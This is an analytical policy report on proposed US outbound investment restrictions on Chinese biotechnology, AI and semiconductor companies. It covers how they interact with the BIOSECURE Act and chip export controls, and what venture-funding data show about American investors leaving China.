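Most large licensing deals seem to fall outside the proposed restrictions. AsiaOne reports that Arcstone Strategy Group, an advisory firm, looked at 56 China-related drug licences since January 2025 that involved at least $50 million in cash and equity, and found that at least nine (16%) had structures that might attract scrutiny under the proposed rule. The count excludes venture investments with no licence attached, which the ban would affect most directly.

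#### New companies built around Chinese drugs

In the NewCo model, a Chinese drugmaker licenses the foreign rights to one or more drugs to a new company outside China. Foreign investors pay for the trials, and the Chinese drugmaker typically receives cash and a minority of the shares. The proposed rule would affect this popular model, according to Barrie's *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* (2026). China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026) also lists "offshore spinoffs" among the deals at risk. Neither description means that the rule would prohibit every NewCo deal.

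Suppose venture funds in Boston put $100 million into a new Delaware company for 70% of its shares, and a drugmaker in Suzhou receives the other 30% in return for the rights to an antibody. The company does not count as Chinese through ownership, because the Chinese stake is below 50%. If the Boston funds later sold a 20% stake in the company to an investor in Shanghai, the combined Chinese stake would reach 50%. The company would become a covered foreign person, and its American owners could no longer invest more in it.

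Even with a smaller Chinese stake, the company might still count as Chinese under the proposed test of "direction or control" if the licence lets the Suzhou drugmaker choose the company's managers. It might also count as Chinese if most of its work takes place in Suzhou, which is quite possible in the first year or two, while the scientists who know the antibody best are still there.

The programme also covers joint ventures with Chinese partners, wherever the venture is located. If the Boston funds and the Suzhou drugmaker set up the company together, the Treasury could treat it as a joint venture even though the Chinese partner owns only 30%. A fund that bought shares from one of the Boston investors a year later would not be forming a joint venture, so it would only have to check whether the company itself counted as Chinese. The text therefore leaves open the possibility of banning the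 first investor and allowing the second, which would be strange.

Even investors who specialise in these deals do not know what counts as restricted. RA Capital, an American investment firm, has drafted a letter asking the Treasury to confirm that investors can take minority stakes in Chinese drugmakers. More than 50 people have signed it, according to AsiaOne.

#### Companies registered in the Cayman Islands

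Many Chinese start-ups register in the Cayman Islands because foreign investors are used to its company law. Under the proposed definition of "principal place of business", such a company would still count as Chinese if it did most of its work in China.

Biotechnology companies often outsource much of their research, which makes it harder to establish where their work is done. A Cayman company might have twelve employees in Boston who choose the drugs and raise the money, while contractors in Shanghai make the compounds and Chinese hospitals run the trials. The company's work is in Boston if measured by its own headcount, but may be in China if measured by spending. An investor would need to know whether the Treasury counts contractors.

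Buying the whole company might not avoid the restrictions. The current rule exempts buyouts of Chinese owners only if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. A start-up that kept its headquarters and main laboratory in Suzhou would still be a covered foreign person under American ownership. If the final version of the proposed rule has the same condition, an American buyer would have to move the business out of China or buy only the rights to its drugs.

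#### An American drugmaker's laboratory in Shanghai

The programme also applies to what American companies build for themselves in China. A Shanghai subsidiary is organised under Chinese law, so it counts as a Chinese company even if an American drugmaker owns all of it. Under the proposed rule, the drugmaker could not open a new laboratory there to develop antibodies.

The Act lets American parents keep funding what their subsidiaries were already doing, so an existing laboratory is in a better position than a new one. But "already doing" is hard to define in drug research, where projects fail and scientists move on to others. If a laboratory has worked on antibodies for ten years and now wants to develop a gene therapy, the company could argue that both are pharmaceutical compounds and therefore the same activity, and the Treasury could reply that gene therapy is a new technology. A move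 into brain-computer interfaces would clearly be new, since they are a separate item on the list.

An American company with no laboratory in China could presumably still hire a Chinese hospital to run a trial, because that is buying a service rather than making an investment.

#### Deals already under negotiation

Investors have started to redesign deals around these distinctions while the rule is still a draft. Josh Resnick, a partner at RA Capital, told AsiaOne that the firm was negotiating fallback terms in case the final rule prohibits equity investments. Chinese drugmakers advised by Locust Walk, an investment bank, were discussing whether to replace equity with licences in two possible deals for cancer and autoimmune treatments. Mike Dybbs of Samsara BioCapital, an American investment firm, had considered a joint venture with a Chinese company but was unsure whether any other structure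 would be worth the money. China's proposed export controls on drug technology, issued six days before the Treasury's draft, have added to the hesitation.

### The BIOSECURE Act

In December 2025, Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts some dealings with Chinese biotechnology companies through federal procurement rules rather than investment rules. The restrictions were part of the same defence act as the COINS Act, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* (2026).

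The Act relies on a list of "biotechnology companies of concern", which the White House budget office must publish by 18 December 2026, a year after enactment. On 27 October, WilmerHale described the list as still forthcoming. Once the government has written the procurement rules, federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company, or sign a contract with a supplier that would use them to carry out the contract.

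If an American drugmaker sells a vaccine to military hospitals and pays a Chinese contractor on the list to make one of the ingredients, it will eventually have to replace the contractor or give up the military contract. It can keep using the contractor for medicines it sells only to private customers. The Act does not stop an American fund from buying shares in the contractor.

| | BIOSECURE Act | Proposed outbound rule |
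|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Federal purchasing, including some purchases by government suppliers | Investment by US persons |
| Which companies it covers | Those on a government list | Any company with the required tie that does a listed activity |
| Who identifies them | The government | The investor |
| Status | Law since December 2025, not yet fully in effect | Draft |

The proposed rule would connect the two systems by prohibiting any otherwise notifiable investment in a company on the BIOSECURE list. This would not change the treatment of investments already covered by the biotechnology ban, but it would matter for a listed company whose only covered activity was in another sector. For example, a company might provide laboratory services outside the proposed biotechnology items and also design simple chips. An investment in that company would normally be notifiable because of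 the chips, but it would be prohibited if the company were on the list.

### The dispute over scope

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published its main recommendations to Congress in April 2025. Most were meant to build up American biotechnology, including at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years and a new office to coordinate policy. The commission also recommended outbound investment rules to keep American capital from supporting Chinese work on certain biotechnologies that could threaten national security. It now supports the Treasury's proposal, although a ban that covers generic insulin and fuel ethanol is broader than what it recommended.

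John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports the proposal for a different reason. In the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), he welcomed it as a step towards medicines that are "researched, developed, and made in America", and complained that American laboratories stood empty while American companies helped China's industry. This is an argument for industrial policy, and it explains the inclusion of ordinary medicines better than the risk of biological weapons does.

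Moolenaar wants to go further than the Treasury. In June 2026 he and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA), which would write biotechnology into the COINS Act and make drug licences subject to Treasury review, according to Ripon Advance's *No offshoring of U.S. biotech industry, says Moolenaar* (2026). He named Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb as companies making "dangerous deals" in China. Bergeson's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* (2026) reports that Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced a Senate version on 6 August. BINSA would remove the odd difference in treatment between the $500 million licence and the $1 million stake, but it would do so by restricting the type of deal that drugmakers use most.

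Industry groups mostly accept the security rationale for the rules but object to their breadth. Jocelyn Ulrich of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represents large drugmakers, told AsiaOne that the rules should address "true national security concerns", such as advances that could serve as bioweapons. She argued that China's growth adds to the world's research capacity and does not replace American leadership. John Crowley, who heads the trade association BIO, warned that "we cannot restrict our way to success", according to MichBio. The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council fears that young American companies will lose access to investment and scientific partners. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patents, raised similar concerns about unintended harm to American biotechnology (C4IP, 2026).

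These groups have a commercial interest, since many of their members buy Chinese drugs or invest in the companies that discover them. But the Treasury has acknowledged part of their case. According to MichBio, the Treasury conceded that the restrictions could themselves damage national security if they created public health risks or harmed American businesses. The Treasury has also asked whether the pharmaceutical item should cover only advanced or frontier technologies, and whether the equipment items should be more tightly defined.

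A frontier test would not give the drugmakers what they want. It would allow investment in makers of generic insulin, which interest few venture investors, and keep the ban on new antibodies and gene therapies, which are the reason American companies go to China. Ulrich's proposal would sort companies by danger instead of novelty, so an investor could back a new cancer drug but not a company that makes a long-understood toxin for weapons research. Her test is better if the aim is to deny China military capability, while a frontier test makes more sense if the aim is to slow a competitor's industry.

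The Treasury could also start by making ordinary drug development notifiable, since the current rule gives officials no reports on such deals.

Many drug companies would remain under a ban even if the biotechnology item were much narrower. Chinese drugmakers that train their own models to design proteins or predict side effects would be developing AI systems, and the proposed rule would prohibit American investment in them for that reason alone. The exemptions that RA Capital requests in its letter for certain pharmaceutical compounds would not help these companies unless the Treasury also changed the AI ban.

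## How investment limits and chip export controls fit together

The proposed bans would stop Americans from investing in Chinese AI and biotechnology companies, but they would not cover sales to those companies. Sales fall under export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. American suppliers may therefore be allowed to sell to a Chinese AI developer even when Americans are barred from investing in it.

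### What each tool controls

Export controls apply to things and technical knowledge, while the investment rules apply to money and the help that comes with it.

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China can apply for a licence, and Commerce can attach conditions. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions for advanced chips. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. Commerce can therefore approve one buyer and refuse another. An investor cannot apply for a licence and can only ask the Treasury for a national-interest exemption.

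The two tools also reach abroad in different ways. Export controls depend on the item and the customer, even outside the United States. American law covers the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because they are advanced chips made with American technology. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the receiving office is in Singapore.

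Whether the investment rules apply depends on who is investing. A venture fund in Munich with no American owners or managers can buy a fifth of a Chinese AI company without breaking American law, but a Munich distributor needs an American licence to send the same company Nvidia chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade association, complained about "the unilateral nature" of the draft of the current investment rule (SIA, 2024).

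### One laboratory under both sets of rules

The table shows which rules apply to an American who deals with a hypothetical private AI lab in Guangzhou. The lab's latest model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The lab has no military customers and is not on any American blacklist. It is considering making its own chips but has not begun.

| What the American does | Export controls | Current investment rule | Proposed investment rule |
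|---|---|---|---|
| Sells it advanced AI chips | Licence needed; the best chips are banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rents it computing power in a Malaysian data centre | Licence needed for the chips if Chinese companies use more than a set amount | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sends it tools for making advanced chips | Licence needed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Works for it as an engineer | Licence needed to share controlled knowledge or help make advanced chips | Not covered | Probably not covered |
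| Buys its shares before it lists on an exchange | Not covered | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Buys its shares on an exchange | Not covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Forms a joint research venture with it to build AI models | Licence needed for any controlled chips or knowledge | Notifiable if the models meet the current tests | Prohibited |
| Downloads and uses its open model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

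A single deal can fall under both sets of rules. If an American toolmaker accepted shares in a Chinese laboratory as payment for its machines, it would need an export licence for the machines and would also be making an investment.

The investment rules are harder to justify as a way to limit the sharing of expertise, because an American engineer could contribute more of it to a Chinese AI laboratory than an investor would. A partner at an American fund who joins the laboratory's board might advise it two days a month, and the proposed rule would ban the investment that put her there. An engineer could work there full time, take part of his salary in shares, and improve its models every day. Export controls limit his work mainly where chips are involved. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they bring no American equipment.

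No rule in the table applies to the open model, because the laboratory has already published it and the American sends nothing to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a category of controls for some models exported from the United States. The category covered certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

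### Borrowed categories and shared blacklists

The investment rules have to define how powerful a chip must be before its designer is off limits to Americans, and the current rule uses Commerce's answer. Commerce scores a chip by its "total processing performance": the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

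1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The current investment rule prohibits American investment in any Chinese company that designs chips in Commerce's main controlled category. A data centre chip falls into that category if its performance score is at least 4,800, or if it has a lower score but high performance relative to its area. The rule also uses Commerce's definition of a supercomputer, and the proposed rule would use export control entries for biomanufacturing equipment.

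Using export-control definitions in investment rules saves work for exporters and investors, who can rely on one set of definitions. But a category can be broad if it only triggers a licence application, because an official still reviews the buyer. In an investment ban, the same category covers harmless companies along with dangerous ones, with no review of individual cases.

Blacklists connect the systems more directly. The current rule prohibits deals that would otherwise only have to be reported to Treasury if the target is on Commerce's Entity List. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the proposed rule would do the same for companies on the Pentagon's 1260H List of Chinese military companies and on the forthcoming list under the BIOSECURE Act. Rhodium Group adds that the ban would apply even if only an affiliate or subsidiary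 of the target is listed.

These lists were never meant as guides for venture investors. The Entity List tells exporters which customers need special licences. The 1260H List mainly affects Pentagon contracts and companies' reputations, and it includes businesses that most people know for civilian products. The Pentagon added Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, in January 2025. (Tencent called the listing a mistake.)

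The lists would matter most for ordinary chips, because those deals would otherwise only have to be reported. Suppose a private company in Wuxi makes simple chips for hearing aids, and its sister company builds ships for the Chinese navy and is on the 1260H List. An American fund could not invest in the chipmaker, but it could invest in an unlisted rival that makes the same chips if it reported the deal.

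A listing can also hurt an investor who has already bought in. If the Pentagon listed the sister company a year after the fund bought its stake, the fund could presumably keep its shares, since the rules apply to new transactions. But it could not join the next funding round, and its percentage of the company would shrink as others invested.

### What the proposed rule would cover besides AI and biotechnology

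For chips, the proposed rule would keep two classes. The table combines Rhodium's account of the proposal with the text of the current rule.

| What the Chinese company works on | Typical use | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeding data quickly to an AI processor | Prohibited above certain technical limits | Prohibited |
| Photonic chips and optics built into chip packages | Carrying data between processors as light | Notifiable in most cases, if covered at all | Prohibited |
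| Compound semiconductors, such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride | Radar, phone chargers, electric cars | Prohibited for making gallium-based chips | Prohibited for a wider group of materials, and for development too |
| Inputs for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | Older machines that print circuits on silicon | Not a separate category | Prohibited |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Satellites and nuclear equipment | Usually notifiable | Prohibited |
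| Fast links between processors in very large computers | AI data centres and supercomputers | Not a separate category | Notifiable |
| Other chips, including assembly and testing | Cars, appliances, phones | Notifiable | Notifiable |

Restrictions on silicon carbide, like those on many of the biotechnology items, are harder to defend because it has civilian uses. It is useful in military electronics, but carmakers also use it to get more range from a battery. The item on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is easier to defend. The United States and its allies keep the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China, so Chinese factories depend on older DUV machines. A Chinese company that made good light sources or lenses for DUV machines would help those factories replace imports.

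Under the proposed rule, investments in makers of equipment for older generations of chips, or for testing and packaging, would be notifiable. This may be a rare case of loosening, since the current rule bans investment in makers of any "front-end" tool for mass production (one that works on the silicon wafer), with no exception for old designs. A likely explanation is that the COINS Act, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, puts only "advanced" semiconductor technology in the prohibited class.

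The chip list shows that the Treasury can still write graded rules when it has technical categories to base them on. Export officials have spent years deciding which memory, tools and processors matter most. Rhodium notes that officials long hesitated to restrict biotechnology because they could not identify comparable bottlenecks there.

The other three sectors need less explanation:

- **Quantum technology.** The current rule prohibits investment in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers. It also covers quantum sensors intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and networks for secure communication or for linking quantum computers, according to Pillsbury's chart of the rules. The COINS Act lists quantum technology in both classes, so the Treasury could make some of this work merely notifiable.
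- **Supercomputing.** The current rule's ban applies to companies that build machines capable of at least 100 million billion high-precision operations a second within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.
- **Hypersonic systems.** Only the proposed rule would cover these. Their military use is obvious, but there are probably few private companies in the field for an American to invest in.

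### Chip controls in December 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Its policy on the next most advanced chips has changed repeatedly since the current investment rule took effect.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration stopped its export in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia would route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

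Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the Commerce Department was licensing a growing group of buyers. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were low partly because Beijing had to approve the imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries. The US was thought to allow each company as many as 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

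Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in its third quarter. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company told investors in November it was no longer shipping them, although the US government had not withdrawn its approval. The announcement came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and one day after Commerce issued a new rule on remote access. Nvidia has left its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H20 and H200, out of its China forecasts.

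That rule addresses a gap in the older controls. They restricted shipments, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, on the scale that gives an H200 about 15,800:

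12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A group of 760 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take a little over a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the current investment rule bans investment in an AI developer. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds up data centres networked to work as one. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

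The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets certain conditions. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Commerce considers the risk of diversion unusually high in those countries. The House had already passed a bill to control remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for chip sales to China.

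Renting chips may have mattered more to Chinese companies than buying them. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. The licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter, which is less than $10 billion a year at that pace. The figures are not directly comparable, because some of the forecast loss would come from customers with no link to China, but the difference is large.

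### Is it incoherent to sell chips and ban investment?

Critics of the administration's policy had their strongest case in the summer of 2026, when Commerce was licensing H200s for Chinese companies and the Treasury was working on an investment ban that would cover developers of even small AI models. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

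At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H200s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. With a licence, an American company could have sold that many chips to a Chinese developer, but an American fund could not have bought a $100,000 stake in the developer once it had used that much computation to train a model. Similarly, Americans may not invest in a Chinese chip designer whose best chip scores 4,800, yet Commerce was willing to license sales of a chip that scores more than three times as much.

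The Associated Press quoted Singleton's argument that capital can help a rival's military as much as technology transfer can. This does not rebut the charge, because if the two are equally dangerous, the government should restrict both.

A government can consistently want Chinese companies to depend on American chips and refuse to help them build replacements. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese buyer, an American company earns the profit, and the buyer must come back for the next generation. An American fund that backs a Chinese chipmaker sends money and skills to a company that could take Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended chip sales on similar grounds, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market.

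This reply works well for investments in Chinese chipmakers but less well for AI laboratories, because a laboratory that buys American chips becomes a stronger competitor even without an American investor. It also leaves the strictest security aim unmet, since a military customer benefits from a better Chinese model whoever owns the chips. The policy makes much more sense as a way to protect American industry than as a way to deny China advanced AI.

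Dependence also requires China to be willing to buy the chips. Beijing refused most H200 deliveries, and Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. If he is right, chip sales produced less leverage than Huang hoped.

The events of November removed much of the contradiction in practice. Nvidia's licensed sales have stopped, and the new remote-access rule limits the renting of chips abroad. Commerce and the Treasury are also working more closely together. Commerce published the rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which wants to ban investment in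 all Chinese AI developers, still chose a numerical threshold for chips three weeks after proposing to abolish the one for AI investments.

### Whether the tools reinforce each other

Limits on investment in Chinese chipmakers matter more when China cannot import chips. Suppose Chinese AI laboratories want 100,000 chips, and domestic factories can make 20,000. If imports are unrestricted, the laboratories buy the other 80,000 abroad. An American investment that helps the factories make 10,000 more would replace some imports but leave the laboratories with the same total. If imports stop, the same investment raises the total from 20,000 to 30,000. Blocking it would then leave the laboratories with fewer chips, provided that nobody else would have made the investment.

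An investment ban adds little to export controls on chipmaking tools, because a factory that cannot buy the machines it needs gains little from extra cash. Money could still make a difference to Chinese companies trying to build substitutes for those machines. This is the best argument for the DUV and memory items in the proposed rule, which would stop Americans from financing replacements for the products that export controls keep from China.

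Export controls make Chinese substitutes for the restricted chips more profitable. Before the controls, a Chinese data centre had little reason to buy a slower domestic chip. Now Chinese suppliers have customers with few alternatives, which attracts private investors and gives the state a reason to spend more. A ban on American investment can keep American funds out, but it does not remove the incentive the chip controls created.

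Selling H200s would weaken that incentive if Chinese companies were free to buy them. The administration therefore faces a trade-off. Chip sales help Chinese AI laboratories now but take business from Chinese chipmakers, while a chip ban holds back the laboratories and leaves that business to the chipmakers. An investment ban is compatible with either policy. Because Beijing is itself limiting H200 imports, the decision is only partly Washington's, and Chinese chipmakers would keep their protected market even if American sales resumed.

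## Whether the rules deny China money and expertise

Supporters of the programme claim that restricting American investors leaves Chinese developers with less capital or know-how than they would otherwise have. A fall in American investment does not prove this, because the Americans might have left anyway and other investors might have taken their place. For money, the claim comes down to simple arithmetic:

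capital denied = American investment the rules stop × (1 − share replaced by others)

Suppose American funds would have invested $500 million in Chinese AI start-ups next year, but the rules block $300 million of that. If Chinese and Gulf investors replace 80% of the blocked money, the start-ups would receive $60 million less than they would have without the rules. The loss of expertise is harder to measure, because a state fund that supplies the same money may have no contacts in Silicon Valley.

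### American venture investment since 2018

*China tech’s venture capital boom is going cold* (Elegant, 2020) reports that American venture investment in China peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018. No single data series covers the period from that peak to the present. For 2022 to early 2024, S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) counts the full value of every round that included an American venture investor, including other investors' money. China Innovation Watch, citing the data company Dealroom, reports that Americans supplied less than 2% of the $6.9 billion Chinese start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2025, down from more than 20% in 2017 and 2018.

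| Period | American venture investment in China | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $17.4 billion | American venture investment |
| 2022 | $8.26 billion (216 deals) | Full value of rounds with an American venture investor |
| 2023 | $3.93 billion (116 deals) | The same |
| First quarter of 2024 | $280 million (21 deals) | The same |
| First quarter of 2025 | Under $140 million | American share of all start-up funding |

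The current rule applied only in the last of these periods. By early 2024, investment was already about $1.1 billion a year, more than 90% below the peak. The definitions differ too much to calculate exact percentages, but most of the fall clearly came before the rule.

American investors' retreat from China was well under way when Biden signed the executive order in August 2023, so the order did not start it. American limited partners made 107 commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2018 and only 31 in 2022, according to PitchBook's *Examining US Investments in China* (2023). Osawa's *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds* reports that large flows of American money to Chinese funds had already stopped when Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business.

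The breakdown by sector gives little evidence that the order had an effect. American-backed rounds in technology, media and telecommunications fell 80%, from about $3.3 billion in 2022 to $653 million in 2023, by S&P Global's figures. Rounds in all other sectors fell only 34%, but a single $2 billion round for the clothing retailer Shein made up most of their 2023 total. Without it, they fell 74%, almost as much as technology.

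The best series for AI counts all foreign investors without separating out Americans. It comes from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a note by the data company PitchBook. The last column is the product of the note's two figures.

| Period | AI venture investment in China | Share of value in deals with a foreign investor | Value of those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
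| Peak of the foreign share, 2018–2021 | $10.6–23.3 billion a year | 9–10% | About $1–2.3 billion a year |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | About $290 million |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | About $750 million |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | About $2 billion |

Foreign investors' share was therefore higher in the current rule's first year than in 2023, and it rose again in early 2026. The 2026 figure comes from only about eight deals, so one large round could account for most of it. A weaker source, the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, also reports that foreign-currency deals in Chinese private equity rebounded, more than doubling to 210 in the first quarter of 2026. Neither source gives the investors' nationality, so Americans may have returned through deals the rule allows, or other foreigners may have replaced them.

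The trend in the AI series is more reliable than the level. The Georgetown researchers, who used another database, found that deals with American investors made up 37% of the total value from 2015 to 2021, nearly four times the peak share in PitchBook's data for all foreign investors. The databases may differ on whether the Chinese arm of an American firm counts as foreign.

### Why the Americans left

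China's own government gave investors reasons to leave. In November 2020, regulators stopped the listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, they opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its listing in New York. Venture funds usually profit by selling their shares after a company lists, so these interventions threatened their main source of profit in China.

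Investors did find it harder to sell their stakes in Chinese AI companies. Tng and George report that the value of these exits, mostly through listings, fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $8.3 billion in 2023. The median wait for an exit grew from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten by 2025, about the life of a typical venture fund.

Chinese investors retreated as well. Start-ups in China had raised $26 billion in 2024 by September, more than 82% below the 2021 peak, and funds denominated in yuan had pulled back along with foreign ones, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). The percentage exaggerates the fall because it compares part of a year with a full one. No American rule stops Chinese funds from backing Chinese start-ups, and whatever made the yuan funds pull back probably drove away many American investors too.

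Political tension also made American investors more cautious. Fortune (2025) reports that PitchBook's analysts blamed the 2024 decline on China's weak economy and friction with Washington. The Asia Business Daily describes a report that attributed the 2019 drop to a cooler Chinese technology market, the trade war, and defensive technology policies that both governments had adopted or were discussing. An investor who stayed out of Chinese chips in 2022 because a ban seemed likely was responding to the rules before they existed. The rules therefore account for more of the decline than their dates alone suggest, though nobody knows how much more.

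Fundraising in the first year of the current rule does not show clearly whether the rule has denied China money. Caixin Global (2026), summarising a report by the consultancy Bain, says dollar funds raised about $4 billion for China in 2025, only 2% less than in 2024. S&P Global (2025) counted $350 million raised by all funds focused on mainland China in the first half of 2025, and cited trade tensions and slow growth. Only the S&P Global figure would be consistent with a sudden fall in fundraising, and S&P Global did not attribute it to the rule.

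When Biden signed the order, analysts and investors told CNN that it would deal Chinese start-ups a "major blow" (Toh, *US investment curbs deal 'major blow' to Chinese startups*). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies* (2023) predicted little effect, partly because American investors were already withdrawing. The figures since then fit the Geneva forecast better. Skadden's lawyers likewise expected no major change in investment flows from the COINS Act, but they wrote nine months before the Treasury proposed to ban investment in all AI developers.

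### Who took their place

The Chinese state has become a much larger investor in AI. Tng and George count fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Shen reports in the South China Morning Post that venture investment in chips rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $22.2 billion in 2023. Half of the 2023 total came from three deals led by city authorities and the manager of the "Big Fund", the state's main investment fund for semiconductors. Those three deals were worth about $11 billion, while the yearly value of American-backed rounds in all sectors fell by about $4 billion.

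Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Big Fund was the lead investor in a planned funding round of up to $7.35 billion for DeepSeek. At that maximum, the round would be worth nearly twice as much as all American-backed rounds in China in 2023 combined.

Large technology companies also fund Chinese start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent together invested more than $46 billion in them between 2008 and 2017, according to *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021). These companies can also offer customers, computing power and a well-known name, some of the benefits that American investors brought. Tng and George find that companies and their investment arms now play a larger role in funding AI hardware and chips, particularly in later rounds.

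Evidence on Gulf investors is thinner. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, joined Shein's 2023 funding round alongside the American firms General Atlantic and Tiger Global. Gulf money was therefore available to a large Chinese company, but this is little evidence of whether a young AI laboratory could raise it. The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* (2023) described global venture firms as "waiting in the wings" and predicted that start-ups would miss American know-how as much as the money.

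Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, points out that the proposed rule would not restrict drug licensing. A Chinese biotechnology company that lost an American shareholder could therefore still raise American money by licensing its drugs.

The closest thing to causal evidence on replacement comes from the trade war that began in 2018. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) compared Chinese industries heavily exposed to the trade war with less exposed ones, before and after it started. Independent venture funds invested less in the exposed industries, partly because the funds were less likely to exit successfully, but government funds did not cut back. In slides on the same research, Gong reports that venture-backed start-ups innovated more in areas where government funds were already active, and suggests that the start-ups were competing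 for the money.

This is good evidence that state funds keep investing when private funds pull back. It is weaker evidence about the programme, because tariffs are a different shock and many of the independent funds were Chinese.

#### Whether the replacement is as good

A state fund may replace lost investment but not the investors' judgement. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China*, a review of earlier research, notes that start-ups seem to do worse when a wholly government-owned manager backs them. It also cites a 2013 study by Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, which found that foreign venture investors did not raise a start-up's overall likelihood of success. If both findings still hold, Chinese companies are worse off when state managers replace private Chinese ones, but not necessarily when Americans leave. However, the 2013 study describes a much younger venture industry, and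 an average across all companies could hide a large benefit for a few chip designers.

The state also tends to favour bigger companies. Early-stage AI investment in China fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to Tng and George, while later-stage funding held up better. Since advice matters most to young companies, they probably bear most of any loss of expertise. But most of the drop in early-stage funding came from Chinese investors, and American rules cannot explain why they invested less.

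Chinese AI companies as a group do not appear short of capital. They raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% from a year earlier, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That is more than PitchBook counted for all of 2025.

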